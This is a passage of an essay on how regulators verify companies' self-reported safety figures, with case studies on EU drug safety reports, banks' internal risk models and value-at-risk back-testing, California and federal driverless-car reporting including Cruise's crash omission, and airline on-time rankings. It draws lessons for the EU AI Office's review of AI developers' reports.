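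A company has an incentive to conclude that its own drug is worth taking, and a set of headings won't prevent that. The main safeguard is an official who reads the report and can disagree. European drug regulators carry out about 900 of these reviews a year, with the advantage of a common structure and vocabulary. The EU's AI Office would have a similar task with the Model Reports described earlier, but perhaps only 30 times a year.

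### How often the reports change anything

*The role of Periodic Safety Update Reports in the safety management* (Ebbers, Mantel-Teeuwisse and colleagues, 2012) examined the outcomes of 70 reports on biotechnology medicines, such as antibodies and hormones, that companies submitted in the EU between July 2008 and June 2010. In 26 cases (37%), the assessment concluded that the official product information for doctors had to change. Leaving aside two products that regulators had already suspended, no assessment concluded that the overall balance of benefit and risk had changed.

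Label changes followed 46% of the reports on drugs up to ten years old, but only 15% (3 of 20) of those on older drugs. This supports less frequent reporting for older drugs, although the sample is small. The findings give less support to the assumption behind the old schedule that reports could become rare after four years, because label changes followed 54% of the reports on drugs between five and ten years old and 38% of those on newer ones. With so few reports, though, this gap could easily be chance.

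The researchers followed 106 new potential concerns that assessors had raised. By the next report, only 7 had led to a label change, while 55 had led to more follow-up and 31 needed nothing further. This isn't necessarily wasted effort, because investigating false alarms is part of the job. But assessors rarely declared a concern closed, and one report had 34 under close monitoring. If the list only grows, the important concerns will eventually become hard to find.

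Under the guideline, periodic reports aren't meant to detect new dangers, but they sometimes do. A 2010 study by Alvarez and others, cited by Ebbers and colleagues, found that periodic reports were the earliest source for 64% of a selection of adverse reactions. In 2025, however, about 68% of the 1,201 potential signals EMA reviewed came from monitoring EudraVigilance. All other sources combined, including periodic reports, trials and published research, supplied the remaining 32%.

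These percentages measure different things. Alvarez and colleagues looked back at a selection of reactions to test whether statistical screening of the database could have detected them sooner. EMA's figure covers unconfirmed possible problems, and only 60 signals went on to its safety committee that year. Still, I expect databases to find most new signals today, because regulators can search them continuously, while the next periodic report may be a year or more away.

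It is also hard to tell what would have happened without the reports. Every drug in the study had to have them, so Ebbers and colleagues had no control group. A label change after a report might have happened anyway, perhaps a few months later. EMA reported that new safety data led to updated product information for 432 medicines in 2025, but not how many of the updates came from periodic reports. The EU could test the reports' effect by choosing some low-risk substances at random, doubling their reporting interval, and checking whether label changes came later.

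### Long reports and the 2012 reform

The reports in the study had a median length of 396 pages, and the longest was 30,901 pages. Without the appendices that listed individual cases, the median was 69 pages. Regulators could get much of this material elsewhere, and companies also had to repeat information in their reports on continuing trials and their risk management plans.

Length didn't guarantee quality. For 66% of the products, assessors found quality problems or wanted the company to add or rearrange data on risks. Some reports lacked an estimate of how many patients had taken the drug, which makes the case counts almost impossible to interpret. The reports also varied considerably in structure and content, even though the common format dated from 1996. Regulators were partly at fault because they asked for data in different ways and had no uniform terminology for their own assessments.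 A template helps assessors notice missing figures, but they still have to check for them and request them.

The 2012 reform was meant to make the reports shorter and more useful. The new ICH guideline added a formal evaluation of benefits. Under it, companies were to match the detail to the importance of the new evidence, and they could reuse whole sections in other safety documents. New EU legislation moved the detailed case listings to EudraVigilance and ended routine reports for many generic and long-established drugs. EMA (2013) then aligned its guidance with the ICH format, for reports with a cut-off after 12 December 2013.

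The guideline deliberately keeps some repetition so that each report makes sense on its own, and a company can reuse an old section if nothing has changed. This helps an assessor who is new to the drug, but one who already knows it has to search for the new text. The guideline does require a list of significant changes to the drug's safety information, although the company needn't supply a version with the changes marked.

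The study by Ebbers and colleagues predates these changes, so its page counts and its 37% figure may be out of date. The number of assessments has changed little since 2021, when EMA counted 911. It fell to 846 in 2023 and was 906 in 2025.

EMA is still adjusting the procedure. In April 2026 it issued a fourth revision of its *Explanatory Note to GVP Module VII* (2026), which deals with problems in the single assessment of nationally licensed medicines. The EU institutions have also reached a political agreement on a much broader reform of pharmaceutical law. EMA's management board expects the reform to significantly change many areas of the agency's work, according to EMA's *Annual activity report 2025* (2026).

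## Banks: standard forms filled with figures from the banks' own models

Unlike drug regulators, bank regulators want a single number. Every bank reports the same ratio, its capital as a percentage of its risk-weighted assets, and must keep it above the same minimum. But many large banks calculate the risk weights with their own models, so two banks can fill in the same box using the same formula and get very different figures for the same loan.

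Capital is the part of a bank's funding that belongs to its shareholders, and it absorbs losses before depositors lose anything. A bank with €10 of capital and €90 of deposits can lose €10 on bad loans and still repay every depositor. Banks tend to prefer less capital than is good for everyone else, because deposit insurance and the prospect of a bailout shift some of their losses onto others.

Regulators require more capital for riskier assets. They give each loan a risk weight, multiply the loan by that weight, and add up the results to get the bank's risk-weighted assets. Under the standard 8% requirement, a €100 million loan needs €8 million of capital at a weight of 100% and €3.2 million at 40%. A bank that gets the weight lowered from 100% to 40% therefore frees €4.8 million of capital without making the loan safer.

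*The Limits of Model-Based Regulation* (Behn, Haselmann and Vig, 2021) describes the two ways of determining a loan's risk weight under Basel II, the international banking rules that Germany introduced in 2007. Under the standard approach, the regulator sets the weight, which is 100% for most unsecured lending to companies. Under the internal approach, the bank estimates the probability that the borrower will default within a year, and this estimate is the most important input to the regulator's formula for the weight. In an advanced version, the bank also estimates how much it would lose in a default.

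### Why regulators accepted banks' own models

The earlier rules, Basel I from 1988, sorted assets into a few broad categories with fixed weights. Suppose one company has a 0.1% chance of defaulting in a year and pays 3% interest, while another has a 2% chance and pays 6%. If both loans need €8 of capital per €100, a bank that wants a high return on its capital has good reason to lend to the riskier company. The bank's loans could become steadily riskier while its capital ratio stayed the same. An inspector who recalculated the ratio would find nothing wrong, because the bank would have followed the rules.

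When banks use internal models, riskier loans require more capital, so the rules no longer penalize banks for lending to safe companies. This is a serious argument for letting companies do some of their own measuring, because a bank knows far more about its borrowers than a regulator can capture in a table of five weights.

Before a bank could use a model's results to set its capital, it had to show supervisors that it had used the model internally for at least three years. It also had to check the model against actual defaults every year. But many banks ended up with more than 100 models and thousands of parameters, which is a lot for a supervisor to track.

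### One company, two default estimates

Behn and colleagues tested whether banks' estimates changed once capital requirements depended on them. Their sample had 1,603 German banks, of which 45 applied to use internal models. Supervisors approved the models one portfolio at a time, so for several years the same bank had some loans under its own models and others under the standard approach. The bank reported default estimates for both groups, but the estimates affected its capital requirements only for loans under the models.

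Suppose a company borrows from two of these banks. The first bank's models already cover its loan, while its loan from the second is still waiting for approval. A company that defaults on one loan generally counts as being in default on all of them, so both banks are estimating the same risk of default, and their estimates should be about the same.

For the same company in the same year, banks' estimates were 22–29% lower when they affected capital requirements than when they didn't. Correcting a gap of that size would raise the capital requirement for a typical loan by 12.5–17.5%.

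The low estimates were also wrong. From 2008 to 2012, banks put the average chance of default for loans covered by the models at 1.8%, but the actual rate was between 2.1% and 3.0%, depending on the year. The gap was widest for the borrowers that banks rated safest.

| Bank's estimate of default within a year | Actual default rate compared with the estimate | Capital per €100 of unsecured lending, from banks' estimates | Capital per €100, from actual defaults |
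|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 0.1% | About 9 times as high | €1.90 | €6.10 |
| 0.1–0.4% | 4.5 times | €3.90 | €7.80 |
| 0.4–1.1% | 2.7 times | €6.70 | €9.40 |
| Over 1.1% | 1.2 times | €13.50 | €14.30 |

Banks had the most to gain from low estimates in the first row, because the regulator's formula is steepest at low probabilities and a small cut there saves a lot of capital. Some of this pattern would appear even if every error were honest, because when loans are sorted by their estimates, the first row collects those whose estimates happened to be too low. But honest errors should also make the estimates in the last row too high, and those were too low as well. Using actual default rates instead of the estimates would have raised the banks' capital requirements for this lending by €34.7 billion, or 76%.

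### Could the banks have been honestly wrong?

Bad luck is unlikely to explain the gap. Although the sample begins with a financial crisis, the gap also appeared in every year of the recovery, and the same banks' estimates for loans under the standard approach were not too low on average. The approved models were slightly better than the others at predicting which companies would default, so the gap was not simply due to worse models.

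Another possibility is that competition selected the optimistic estimates. Suppose three banks honestly estimate a company's chance of default at 0.3%, 0.5% and 0.7%. The first bank needs the least capital for the loan, so it can offer the best terms and win the business. The official register then records only the 0.3% estimate.

Behn and colleagues can't exclude this explanation, but they have some evidence against it. Banks charged higher interest on loans under the models, even to the same company in the same year. A bank that sincerely believed a loan was safer would have little reason to charge more for it. This evidence is only suggestive, because the researchers could work out interest rates for only a small part of the sample, and a loan's interest rate depends on more than the chance of default.

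They also found that banks didn't cut their estimates for existing loans when a portfolio moved to the models. Supervisors would probably have noticed such a cut. The gap was larger for new loans. This could have happened if loan officers stopped recording unfavourable impressions that are hard for an outsider to check, such as doubts about a company's managers. The researchers say they aren't accusing the banks of fraud. Their same-company comparison is strong evidence that tying capital to the estimates made them less accurate, but weaker evidence that anyone intended this.

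Supervisors were also poorly placed to notice the problem, because they assessed models one at a time, had data on fewer defaults than the researchers, and didn't see the interest rates. The banks that adopted internal models expanded their lending by about 9% relative to the others. Only the largest banks could afford the models, so the reform favored the banks whose failure would do the most damage.

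### Back-testing

Trading is easier to check than lending because the results arrive every day. Banks measure trading risk with value-at-risk. If a bank reports a one-day value-at-risk of €10 million at the 99% level, it expects to lose more than that on only one trading day in 100. In back-testing, regulators count the days on which losses exceed the figure, known as exceptions, and compare the total with the number expected from an accurate model.

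A year has about 250 trading days, so an accurate model should produce two or three exceptions. A bank with up to four exceptions is in the green zone, one with five to nine is in the yellow zone, and one with ten or more is in the red zone. In the green zone, the bank scales its reported figure up from one day to ten, and the capital requirement is generally three times the result. The multiplier rises through the yellow zone and reaches four in the red zone, where the regulator can also stop the bank from using its model.

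Back-testing does verify banks' models, but it can flag accurate ones and miss inaccurate ones. If exceptions are independent of each other, an accurate model still has about an 11% chance of five or more in a year. A bank whose model doubles the expected number of exceptions has about a 44% chance of staying in the green zone. A value-at-risk that is 12% too low is enough to double that number if daily gains and losses follow a bell curve.

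The penalty is also rather weak. Suppose an honest ten-day figure would be €100 million, which at a multiplier of three means €300 million of capital. A bank that reports €70 million needs only €210 million. If it is later caught and its multiplier rises to four, it needs €280 million, still less than the honest €300 million. The threat to withdraw the model therefore matters more than the multiplier, at least for a bank willing to under-report by more than a quarter.

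Timing makes this worse, because the bank saves capital now and incurs the penalty some quarters later. The saving is most tempting when capital is scarce. *The Strategic Under-Reporting of Bank Risk* (Begley, Purnanandam and Zheng, 2017) tested whether banks under-report risk at such times, using 497 quarterly observations from 16 large banks in the United States, Canada and Europe between 2002 and 2013.

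Their test relies on the fact that a bank taking bigger risks should report a bigger value-at-risk but still have an exception on only one day in 100. If exceptions become more common when a bank is short of capital, greater risk-taking alone can't explain the increase, so the reported figure must be too low.

Begley and colleagues found that banks understated their risk more when they had less capital. When a bank's capital was one standard deviation lower at the start of a quarter, it had 1.17 more exceptions during the quarter (days when its losses exceeded its model's estimate), compared with an average of 0.54. With some simplifying assumptions, they estimate that such a bank was reporting about 20% too little risk. The effect was much larger in the last quarter of 2008, just after Lehman Brothers collapsed, when regulators most needed reliable figures. In that quarter, one standard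 deviation less capital went with 4.35 more exceptions.

The analysis adjusts for conditions that all banks faced in the same quarter and for lasting differences between banks, such as the skill of their modellers. The first adjustment matters because market turmoil could have caused many of these exceptions. The average bank had 0.09 a quarter before the crisis and 1.52 during it.

A harder objection is that some banks were unprepared for the crisis, so their models failed and their capital fell at the same time. Begley and colleagues tried to distinguish unpreparedness from gaming by comparing banks on either side of the boundary between the green and yellow zones. A bank already heading for yellow has less to lose from another exception, while the quality of its model shouldn't suddenly change at the boundary. Banks on the yellow side averaged 2.38 exceptions in the next quarter, against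 0.28 on the green side.

This test is clever, but only 24 observations were on the yellow side. Banks with bad models also have more exceptions both before and after any given date, and 24 observations are too few to show convincingly that the number of exceptions jumps at the boundary. The link between low capital and exceptions is more persuasive, though how much of it was deliberate remains uncertain.

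### One portfolio, 17 answers

Banks are difficult to compare because they hold different assets. The Basel Committee, the international body of bank supervisors that writes the Basel rules, therefore asked banks to calculate the risk of the same imaginary portfolios.

The second trading report of the Basel Committee's *Regulatory Consistency Assessment Programme (RCAP)* (2013) compares results from seventeen banks in nine countries, which ran their models on a set of invented trading positions in June 2013. For the portfolio that combined all the main positions, the implied capital requirement ranged from €6.3 million to €19.7 million. Supervisors in different countries apply different multipliers, but setting them all to three did not change either end of the range.

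The banks' modelling choices explained most of the spread. A bank that calibrates its model on one calm year will report less risk than a bank that also includes a crisis, and the rules may have allowed both. When the Committee recalculated value-at-risk using the same length of data and the same two other settings for every bank, the variation fell by only about a third. The rest came from how each bank worked out what the portfolio would have gained or lost on past days. Much of the disagreement may therefore remain even if a regulator fixes the obvious settings.

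The exercise didn't test whether any bank was gaming the rules, and it had no correct answer to compare the results with, so the bank that reported €6.3 million might have had the best model. Mariathasan, Merrouche and Sizova offer some evidence about motive. In data they collected by hand, reported risk varied systematically with a bank's simulation method, holding period and amount of historical data, and banks with little capital tended to choose less conservative methods.

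For loans, the July report of the Basel Committee's *Regulatory Consistency Assessment Programme (RCAP)* (2013) compared how 32 banks assessed a common list of governments, banks and large companies. The banks mostly agreed on which borrowers were riskier but disagreed about how risky they were. Switching to the group's median risk weights could raise or lower a bank's capital ratio of 10% by as much as two percentage points, though the change was less than one point for 22 of the 32 banks.

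Supervisors who visited some of the banks heard fairly innocent explanations. Large companies and governments rarely default, so banks have little data on them, and some banks had filled the gap with data on medium-sized companies. The Committee also estimated that up to three quarters of the variation in average risk weights between real banks came from differences in what they owned. Accusing the banks with the lowest average risk weights of cheating would therefore often be wrong.

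The same method could work for AI developers. A regulator could send every company an identical invented log of 10,000 code changes and ask for the review rate. If the answers were 40%, 57%, 70% and 100%, the regulator would know that its definition was too loose before it received any real reports. The exercise wouldn't show whether a company's real log was accurate.

### Common tables and tighter limits

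The Committee's 2013 reports proposed less freedom in modelling and better disclosure, with standard definitions and templates. Its disclosure standard of January 2015 introduced common tables, including one that puts banks' default estimates in the same row as the default rates that followed. This is a good use of a template because investors can compare the two, though a bank can still make a low estimate.

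The main reforms, in December 2017, stopped banks from using the advanced approach for loans to large companies and other banks, and set minimum values for several estimates. For loans to companies, the lowest default rate a bank may estimate is 0.05%. The German data suggests that this minimum would have little effect. In the safest band, banks' average estimate was 0.06%, already above the minimum, while the actual default rate was 0.53%.

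The Committee didn't want to remove all the differences between models. If every bank used the same model, they might all try to sell the same assets when it showed high risk, which could turn a brief market fall into a crisis. Any mistake in a single prescribed model would also affect every bank at once.

### The output floor

The 2017 package also sets an output floor, which limits how far a bank's own models can reduce its total risk-weighted assets. The bank calculates the total twice, once with its approved models and once with only the standard formulas. If the first total is less than 72.5% of the second, the bank must use 72.5% of the second instead.

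Suppose the standard formulas give €100 billion and the bank's models give €40 billion. The bank has to count €72.5 billion, so at 8% it needs €5.8 billion of capital instead of €3.2 billion. If its models had given €80 billion, the floor would have made no difference.

The floor's great advantage is that it doesn't depend on anyone proving a model wrong. A bank whose honest figure is €60 billion gains nothing by reporting €40 billion, because it has to count €72.5 billion either way. The floor limits the reward for understating the figure but doesn't remove it, since a bank whose honest figure is €95 billion can still lower it to €72.5 billion.

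The floor might not have caught much of the problem in Germany. In Behn and colleagues' sample, the average risk weight was 49% for loans under the banks' models and 61.6% for the same banks' loans under the standard approach. The first figure is about 80% of the second, which is above the floor. This comparison is rough, because the two groups contained different loans and the standard formulas have since changed, but it suggests that a floor is better at catching extreme figures than moderate under-reporting by many banks.

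A floor also works only if the bank can't influence it. The 2013 trading exercise included a floor for certain complex positions, but the banks calculated it using default and loss estimates from their own models. The floor varied more from bank to bank than any other risk measure for those positions.

Defenders of internal models also have a good objection. A bank with safe loans may need capital for €72.5 billion when its true figure is €40 billion. As long as the floor determines its requirement, the bank can replace a loan to a safe company with one to a riskier company in the same category without needing more capital. Internal models were supposed to fix this flaw in Basel I. More detailed categories in the standard formulas reduce the problem, but a bank can still look for the riskiest loans within each one.

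Countries have implemented the reforms unevenly, as Grant Thornton's *The Tower of Basel III* describes for the EU, the UK and the United States. The EU's Capital Requirements Regulation has applied the floor since January 2025. The floor is 55% for 2026, so the bank in the example would count €55 billion, and it rises to 72.5% by 2030. The UK plans to start in January 2027. The United States has had a different kind of floor since the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, under which a large bank's requirement can't fall below what the generally applicable rules would give. According to the Basel Committee's *RCAP Thematic assessments*, countries have to finish implementing the reforms before the Committee can test again whether banks' figures are consistent.

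## Driverless cars: disengagement counts and crash reports

California could not check the safety figure it collected from companies testing driverless cars against later outcomes, whereas a bank supervisor can eventually compare a default estimate with the loans that go bad. From 2014 the state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) required the companies to report "disengagements", the occasions when a human had to take over from the software or switch it off. Since 2021, the same companies have also had to report crashes to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal regulator of vehicle safety. It is much harder for a company to exclude a crash by defining the term narrowly, but crash reports also have gaps.

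### What counted as a disengagement

The California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle's April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026), a briefing for legislators, gives the old definition. A company had to report that the autonomous mode had been deactivated in any of three situations:

- someone or something detected a failure of the technology
- safe operation required the test driver to take immediate manual control
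- in a car without a driver, the safety of the vehicle, its occupants or the public required it

A detected failure usually leaves a trace in the software's logs, but the company itself had to judge whether safety required a takeover, based on what the car would have done next. Even the California DMV was inconsistent about the scope. When it abolished the measure, its *Final Statement of Reasons* (2026) described the old duty as covering any deactivation, including precautionary and routine ones, which is much broader than the definition.

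The reporting year ran from 1 December to 30 November, and reports were due on 1 January. Companies reported their test miles, the number of disengagements, and the circumstances and location of each. The reports excluded testing on private roads, in other states and in simulation. The DMV enforced the deadline, and once suspended a company's testing permit for not filing, according to CollisionWeek's *Autonomous Vehicle Permit Holders Reported Nearly 2 Million Test Miles in California* (2021). Disengagements left out of a report are much harder to notice than a missing report.

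### Miles per disengagement

Anyone with a count and a mileage can calculate a rate, as the campaign group Consumer Watchdog did in *New CA DMV Numbers Show Uber Robotaxi Partner Nuro Could Not Go* (2026).

| Company and year | Test miles | Disengagements | Miles per disengagement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zoox, 2025 | 1,213,646 | 20 | 60,682 |
| Waymo, 2025 | 3,346,709 | 174 | 19,234 |
| Nuro, 2025 | 157,561 | 244 | 646 |
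| Nuro, 2024 | 210,544 | 103 | 2,044 |

Five days earlier, the DMV had published the data with a warning, in *Autonomous Vehicle Permit Holders in California* (2026), that the reports were "not designed for comparative analysis across companies". The warning was justified, because the reports covered only driving under testing permits. They excluded Waymo's most established driving, its commercial taxi service, which runs under a deployment permit and accounted for much of the 61.5 million miles Waymo drove in California between 2023 and the third quarter of 2025. Zoox's disengagement rate was about a third of Waymo's, and chance is an unlikely explanation, because at Waymo's rate Zoox would have had about 63 disengagements instead of 20. But Waymo's test miles may well have been on harder roads or with newer software.

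Nuro's miles per disengagement fell by two thirds in a year. Its software may have got worse, or it may have started testing somewhere more difficult to prepare for its planned taxi service with Uber, but the figure alone doesn't show which.

The definition left companies a lot of freedom, as a hypothetical example shows. Suppose a company's cars drive 10,000 test miles and its drivers take over 50 times. The software had failed in 10 of those cases, and the driver thought the car was about to do something dangerous in another 15. The other 25 were precautions, because the company tells its drivers to take over near schools and fire engines.

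| Which takeovers the company counts | Disengagements | Miles per disengagement |
|---|---|---|
| All of them | 50 | 200 |
| Failures and dangerous situations | 25 | 400 |
| Failures only | 10 | 1,000 |

The company could also raise its average by testing on easier roads. If its cars average 5,000 miles per disengagement on freeways and 500 in cities, a test programme with 10% of its miles on freeways averages about 550 miles per disengagement. With 90% of the miles on freeways, the same cars average about 2,600.

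Test policy is the most worrying of the three, because it affects what happens on the road. A company that counts every takeover could double its rate from 200 to 400 by dropping the rule about schools and fire engines. It could improve the rate further by telling drivers to wait slightly longer before intervening. Nuclear operators raised the same objection to counting manual scrams, but a threshold excluded their first three, whereas every takeover made a driverless car company look worse.

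The companies made a similar argument to the DMV, saying that many disengagements were discretionary or routine, especially with a test driver in the car, and that other measures were more directly related to safety. They also opposed a proposal to expand disengagement reporting, partly because of the work involved. Their argument about the measure was mostly right, although they had an obvious interest in getting rid of an embarrassing figure. The DMV accepted it and dropped the measure.

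### California's replacement measures

The DMV adopted its new rules on 28 April 2026. They replace the disengagement count with several narrower reports, which also cover commercial driving in most cases.

| Report | What counts | Where it applies |
|---|---|---|
| System failures | A malfunction stops the software from driving reliably, and a human takes over | Testing with a driver, and commercial use |
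| Immobilisations | A driverless car stops in a traffic lane and a human has to retrieve or drive it | Driverless testing, and commercial use |
| Hard braking | The car slows by at least 3 metres per second, braking at over 5 m/s² for at least half a second, where the speed limit is 35 mph or more | Testing only |
| Miles | Distance driven in autonomous mode | Testing and commercial use |
| Crashes | Whatever the federal order covers | Testing and commercial use |

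The California DMV's *Order to Adopt* makes the first four reports monthly for test vehicles. The duty to file them began 120 days after the rules took effect, which was 26 August 2026 if they took effect on the day of adoption. Each report has a standard electronic template with a data dictionary that defines the fields, formats and units. A company with nothing to report must say so, which lets the DMV distinguish a month without failures from a missing report.

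The hard-braking measure is close to an ideal prescribed metric because software can extract it from the car's records without anyone judging whether the braking was justified. The template also has a field for the object the car's software identified as the reason for braking, and one of the options is "no recognized object". That should help the DMV find cars that brake for nothing, which matters because rear-end collisions made up 58% of the autonomous vehicle crashes reported to it between 2018 and 2022.

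The count of hard-braking events still doesn't measure safety. A company could report no events by programming its cars to brake no harder than 4.9 m/s². The cars would be safer if they stayed under that limit by spotting hazards earlier, but more dangerous if they braked too weakly when a child ran into the road.

The system-failure report leaves more to judgement. A company must report a failure even if a simulation predicts that nothing bad would have happened, which prevents one evasion. But suppose the software works as designed and still misjudges a cyclist, so the test driver grabs the wheel. The old definition counted this as a disengagement because safety required the takeover. Under the new one, the company could argue that nothing malfunctioned. California has removed many irrelevant takeovers from the count, but it may also have removed some of the most informative ones.

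Immobilisations were a serious gap in the old system because disengagement reports didn't cover commercial driving. The DMV used to learn about stranded robotaxis from news reports and social media. According to the Assembly's briefing, Waymo's cars stopped 1,593 times for two minutes or more during a power cut in San Francisco on 20 December 2025, and one call from the city's dispatchers stayed on hold for 53 minutes.

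The new report might not capture them all either. Its definition requires a human to retrieve or drive the car, but most of Waymo's cars eventually finished their trips. A car that blocked a junction for 20 minutes and then moved off after advice from a remote assistant might not count, although the template does list a remote assistant's command among the ways of moving a car. The DMV could settle this by publishing an answer, as the NRC does for nuclear plants.

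The new rules also create a record that starts with the police. Since 1 July 2026, officers have been able to issue a notice when they see a driverless car apparently break a traffic law, and the company has 72 hours to send it to the DMV. But if an officer pulls the car over and leaves the notice inside, the DMV depends on the company to forward it, so a copy sent directly by the police would be a much better check.

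### The federal crash order

NHTSA issued its crash reporting rules in June 2021 as Standing General Order 2021-01. Before then, its sources of prompt crash notifications were limited and generally inconsistent between manufacturers, according to the law firm Ballard Spahr (2023). The order covers automated driving systems and "Level 2" driver assistance, in which the car steers and controls its speed but a human must supervise.

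The order covers a crash if the system was in use at any time in the 30 seconds before impact. This window is well drafted, since a crash could otherwise be left out of the data if the system handed control back one second before impact. The form has fields for the time and place, the vehicle, the road conditions, what each party was doing, the speed before impact and the worst injury, as well as a written account.

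The order originally gave companies one day to report a serious crash, according to FleetOwner's *NHTSA institutes ADAS crash reporting* (2021). Less serious crashes of driverless systems went into a monthly report, due on the 15th of the next month. NHTSA has amended the order three times. The August 2021 amendment came within weeks of the original order. The one that took effect in May 2023 mostly adopted changes the industry had requested and wrote existing practice into the text.

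NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025), in force since 16 June 2025, changed more. Companies now have five days to report a crash that kills someone, sends someone to hospital, sets off an airbag or involves a pedestrian or cyclist. For driverless systems, the five-day deadline also applies if a vehicle needs towing after the crash. Companies must include other driverless crashes in their monthly report only if the crashes probably caused more than $1,000 of property damage. *NHTSA Announces New Policies to Promote Autonomous Vehicles*, by the law firm Sidley, concludes that the amendment significantly eased some duties but kept the basic structure.

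A five-day deadline gives a company more time to establish the facts and to choose its words. The damage threshold excludes trivial scrapes, but whether a crash is reported can then depend on the company's own repair estimate. The threshold also makes trends harder to interpret, because a fall in reported minor crashes after June 2025 could be due to the new rule.

California's 2026 rules require companies to send the DMV their full federal reports for crashes in the state, and to keep using the June 2025 version if NHTSA rescinds the order.

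### Crash counts without miles

The federal order requires companies to report crashes, but not how far their cars drove without one. According to the Los Angeles Times' *L.A. now has more driverless cars, involved in more crashes* (2026), Waymo reported 69 crashes in Los Angeles County in 2024 and 219 in 2025. Its fleet was growing quickly, so the increase alone doesn't show whether its cars became more dangerous. Infobae's *Waymo triplicó los choques de sus robotaxis en Los Ángeles* (2026), which relays the newspaper's analysis, reports that the rate fell from 57 crashes per million miles to fewer than six.

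Comparisons between companies have the same problem. Waymo was involved in 536 (94%) of the 572 autonomous vehicle crashes reported in California in 2026 by 19 November, according to Land Line's *California to Waymo* (2026). Its crash rate per mile would match its competitors' if it also drove 94% of the miles, but their rate would be more than six times Waymo's if it drove 99%.

Researchers have had to get mileage figures from other sources, usually the company. Waymo publishes its mileage by city, including 68.6 million miles in Phoenix up to December 2025. Tucson.com's *Data: Waymo robotaxis in Phoenix crash less than humans* (2026) reports the company's results there as 0.58 crashes with an injury per million miles, compared with an estimated 1.98 for human drivers. For crashes with a serious injury or death, the rates were 0.01 and 0.10.

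The second comparison depends on very few crashes. A rate of 0.01 over 68.6 million miles implies roughly one crash, where human drivers would have had about seven. If Waymo's cars were no safer than people, a result that good would happen by chance less than 1% of the time, so the difference probably isn't luck. But two more serious crashes would triple the rate.

The human crash rate needs as much care as the mileage, because drivers often don't report a scraped bumper, whereas a robotaxi company must report minor crashes that meet the federal criteria. In 43% of Waymo's collisions across all its markets, the impact changed a vehicle's speed by less than one mile per hour. Comparing all crashes would therefore be unfair to Waymo, and comparing injuries or airbag deployments is fairer. The roads should also be similar, since a robotaxi that stays in sunny cities shouldn't be compared with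 drivers on icy mountain roads.

Even a correct rate doesn't show who caused the crashes. Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos* (2026) examined 78 Waymo crashes between August 2025 and March 2026 that caused an injury or set off an airbag. Waymo probably drove more than 100 million miles in that period, so the rate was below 0.8 per million miles. In 48 of the crashes, another vehicle hit the Waymo from behind. Waymo wrote the accounts and has an interest in blaming the other driver, but it would have difficulty inventing 48 rear-end collisions that left damage and often a police report.

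California's new mileage reports give the DMV its own denominator for calculating rates. Companies still supply the mileage figures, but these are fairly easy to check against vehicle records.

### A freeway ban without a collision

Crash data also misses dangerous behavior that doesn't end in a crash, as one incident in the same review shows. In October 2025, a Waymo drove onto a freeway near the Golden Gate Bridge by mistake and stopped in the right-hand lane. Four vehicles got around it safely. More than two minutes after it stopped, a fifth hit a pickup truck while trying to pass, and the truck fell more than 15 feet onto a road below. If the fifth driver had also got past, there would have been no crash to report, though the Waymo would have been just as dangerous.

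On 11 November 2026 the DMV banned Waymo's driverless cars from California's freeways after they repeatedly entered active construction zones and one tried to pass police vehicles that were slowing traffic, according to CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents* (2026). Waymo said the construction-zone incidents on US 101 involved no collisions or injuries. They therefore didn't belong in the crash data. They also weren't necessarily immobilisations or hard braking, and no test driver was there to take over.

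The ban came while Waymo's crash rate per mile was falling, as the Los Angeles Times' *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways* (2026) points out. A car may be safer than a human driver on ordinary streets and still be a serious danger to a road crew, and an average over millions of miles will barely reflect that danger until a car hits someone.

### What Cruise left out

On 2 October 2023, a hit-and-run driver in San Francisco knocked a pedestrian into the path of a driverless car run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The car hit her and stopped. It then started moving again, apparently to pull over, and dragged her about 20 feet.

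The crash met the federal criteria, and Cruise reported it to NHTSA on time, but its early reports of the collision left out the dragging. The form had fields for what the car was doing before the impact but not after it, so the most important fact would appear only if Cruise included it in its written account.

California's DMV had a similar experience. It said that Cruise had shown it video of the crash only up to the car's first stop, and that it learned about the dragging from another government agency. The DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permits later that month. The omission might have lasted much longer if the two agencies had not shared information.

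In 2024 Cruise agreed to pay NHTSA a $1.5 million civil penalty for the incomplete reports. It also admitted to federal prosecutors that it had filed a false report, and paid a $500,000 criminal fine. These sums are about the size of the maximum penalties in the California and New York AI laws, and were small for a subsidiary of General Motors. Losing the permits did Cruise far more harm than the fines. It never regained permission to drive without a human, and General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi service.

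The set form was still useful because it required Cruise to report the crash in writing within a day, rather than wait until the end of the year or decide the crash was too minor to mention. Investigators could then compare a dated statement with the video, and prosecutors could charge Cruise with filing a false report. A box for movement after impact would have made the omission harder, because Cruise would have had to enter something false rather than leave the movement out.

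But a better box on the form would have covered only this omission, and regulators discovered it because they saw the rest of the recording. California's 2026 rules let the DMV demand video and sensor data after a crash, but the recording that companies must keep need only cover the 30 seconds before a collision. Cruise's video from those 30 seconds would have ended before the car hit anyone, so it would not have shown what Cruise left out.

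## Flight delays, nursing homes and pollution: what changed when companies no longer kept the record

Regulators caught Cruise's omission because they could compare its report with a video. But a single scandal can't show how often reported figures are wrong, or how much more accurate they become when someone other than the company keeps the record. Researchers have studied both questions in four other fields where the regulator had already fixed what to measure, but the method of recording or checking it varied.

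| Figure | Who gained from a flattering figure | What differed or changed |
|---|---|---|
| Share of US flights arriving on time | Airlines, and sometimes their staff | Devices recorded arrivals on some planes, staff on others |
| Staffing in US nursing homes | The homes | Payroll data replaced the homes' own totals |
| Particles in the air of Chinese cities | Local governments | Automatic monitors replaced local reporting |
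| Pollution from factories in Gujarat, India | The factories, and auditors who wanted their business | Some factories could no longer choose or pay their auditor |

### Airlines and the 15-minute rule

Since September 1987 the US Department of Transportation has required large airlines to report how late their flights arrive. Every month it ranks the airlines by the share of flights that reach the gate less than 15 minutes behind schedule. The department collects the exact delay, but the ranking uses only the cutoff. An airline can therefore improve its score by cutting a delay from 15 minutes to 14, but not by cutting one from 90 minutes to 20.

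Some airlines paid their staff bonuses based on the ranking. Continental had the worst average ranking of the ten reporting airlines in 1994. In February 1995 it began paying each full-time employee $65 for every month it ranked in the top five, and TWA started a similar scheme in June 1996. *Quality Disclosure and Gaming* (Forbes, Lederman and Tombe, 2011) tested whether these airlines then gave special treatment to flights close to the cutoff.

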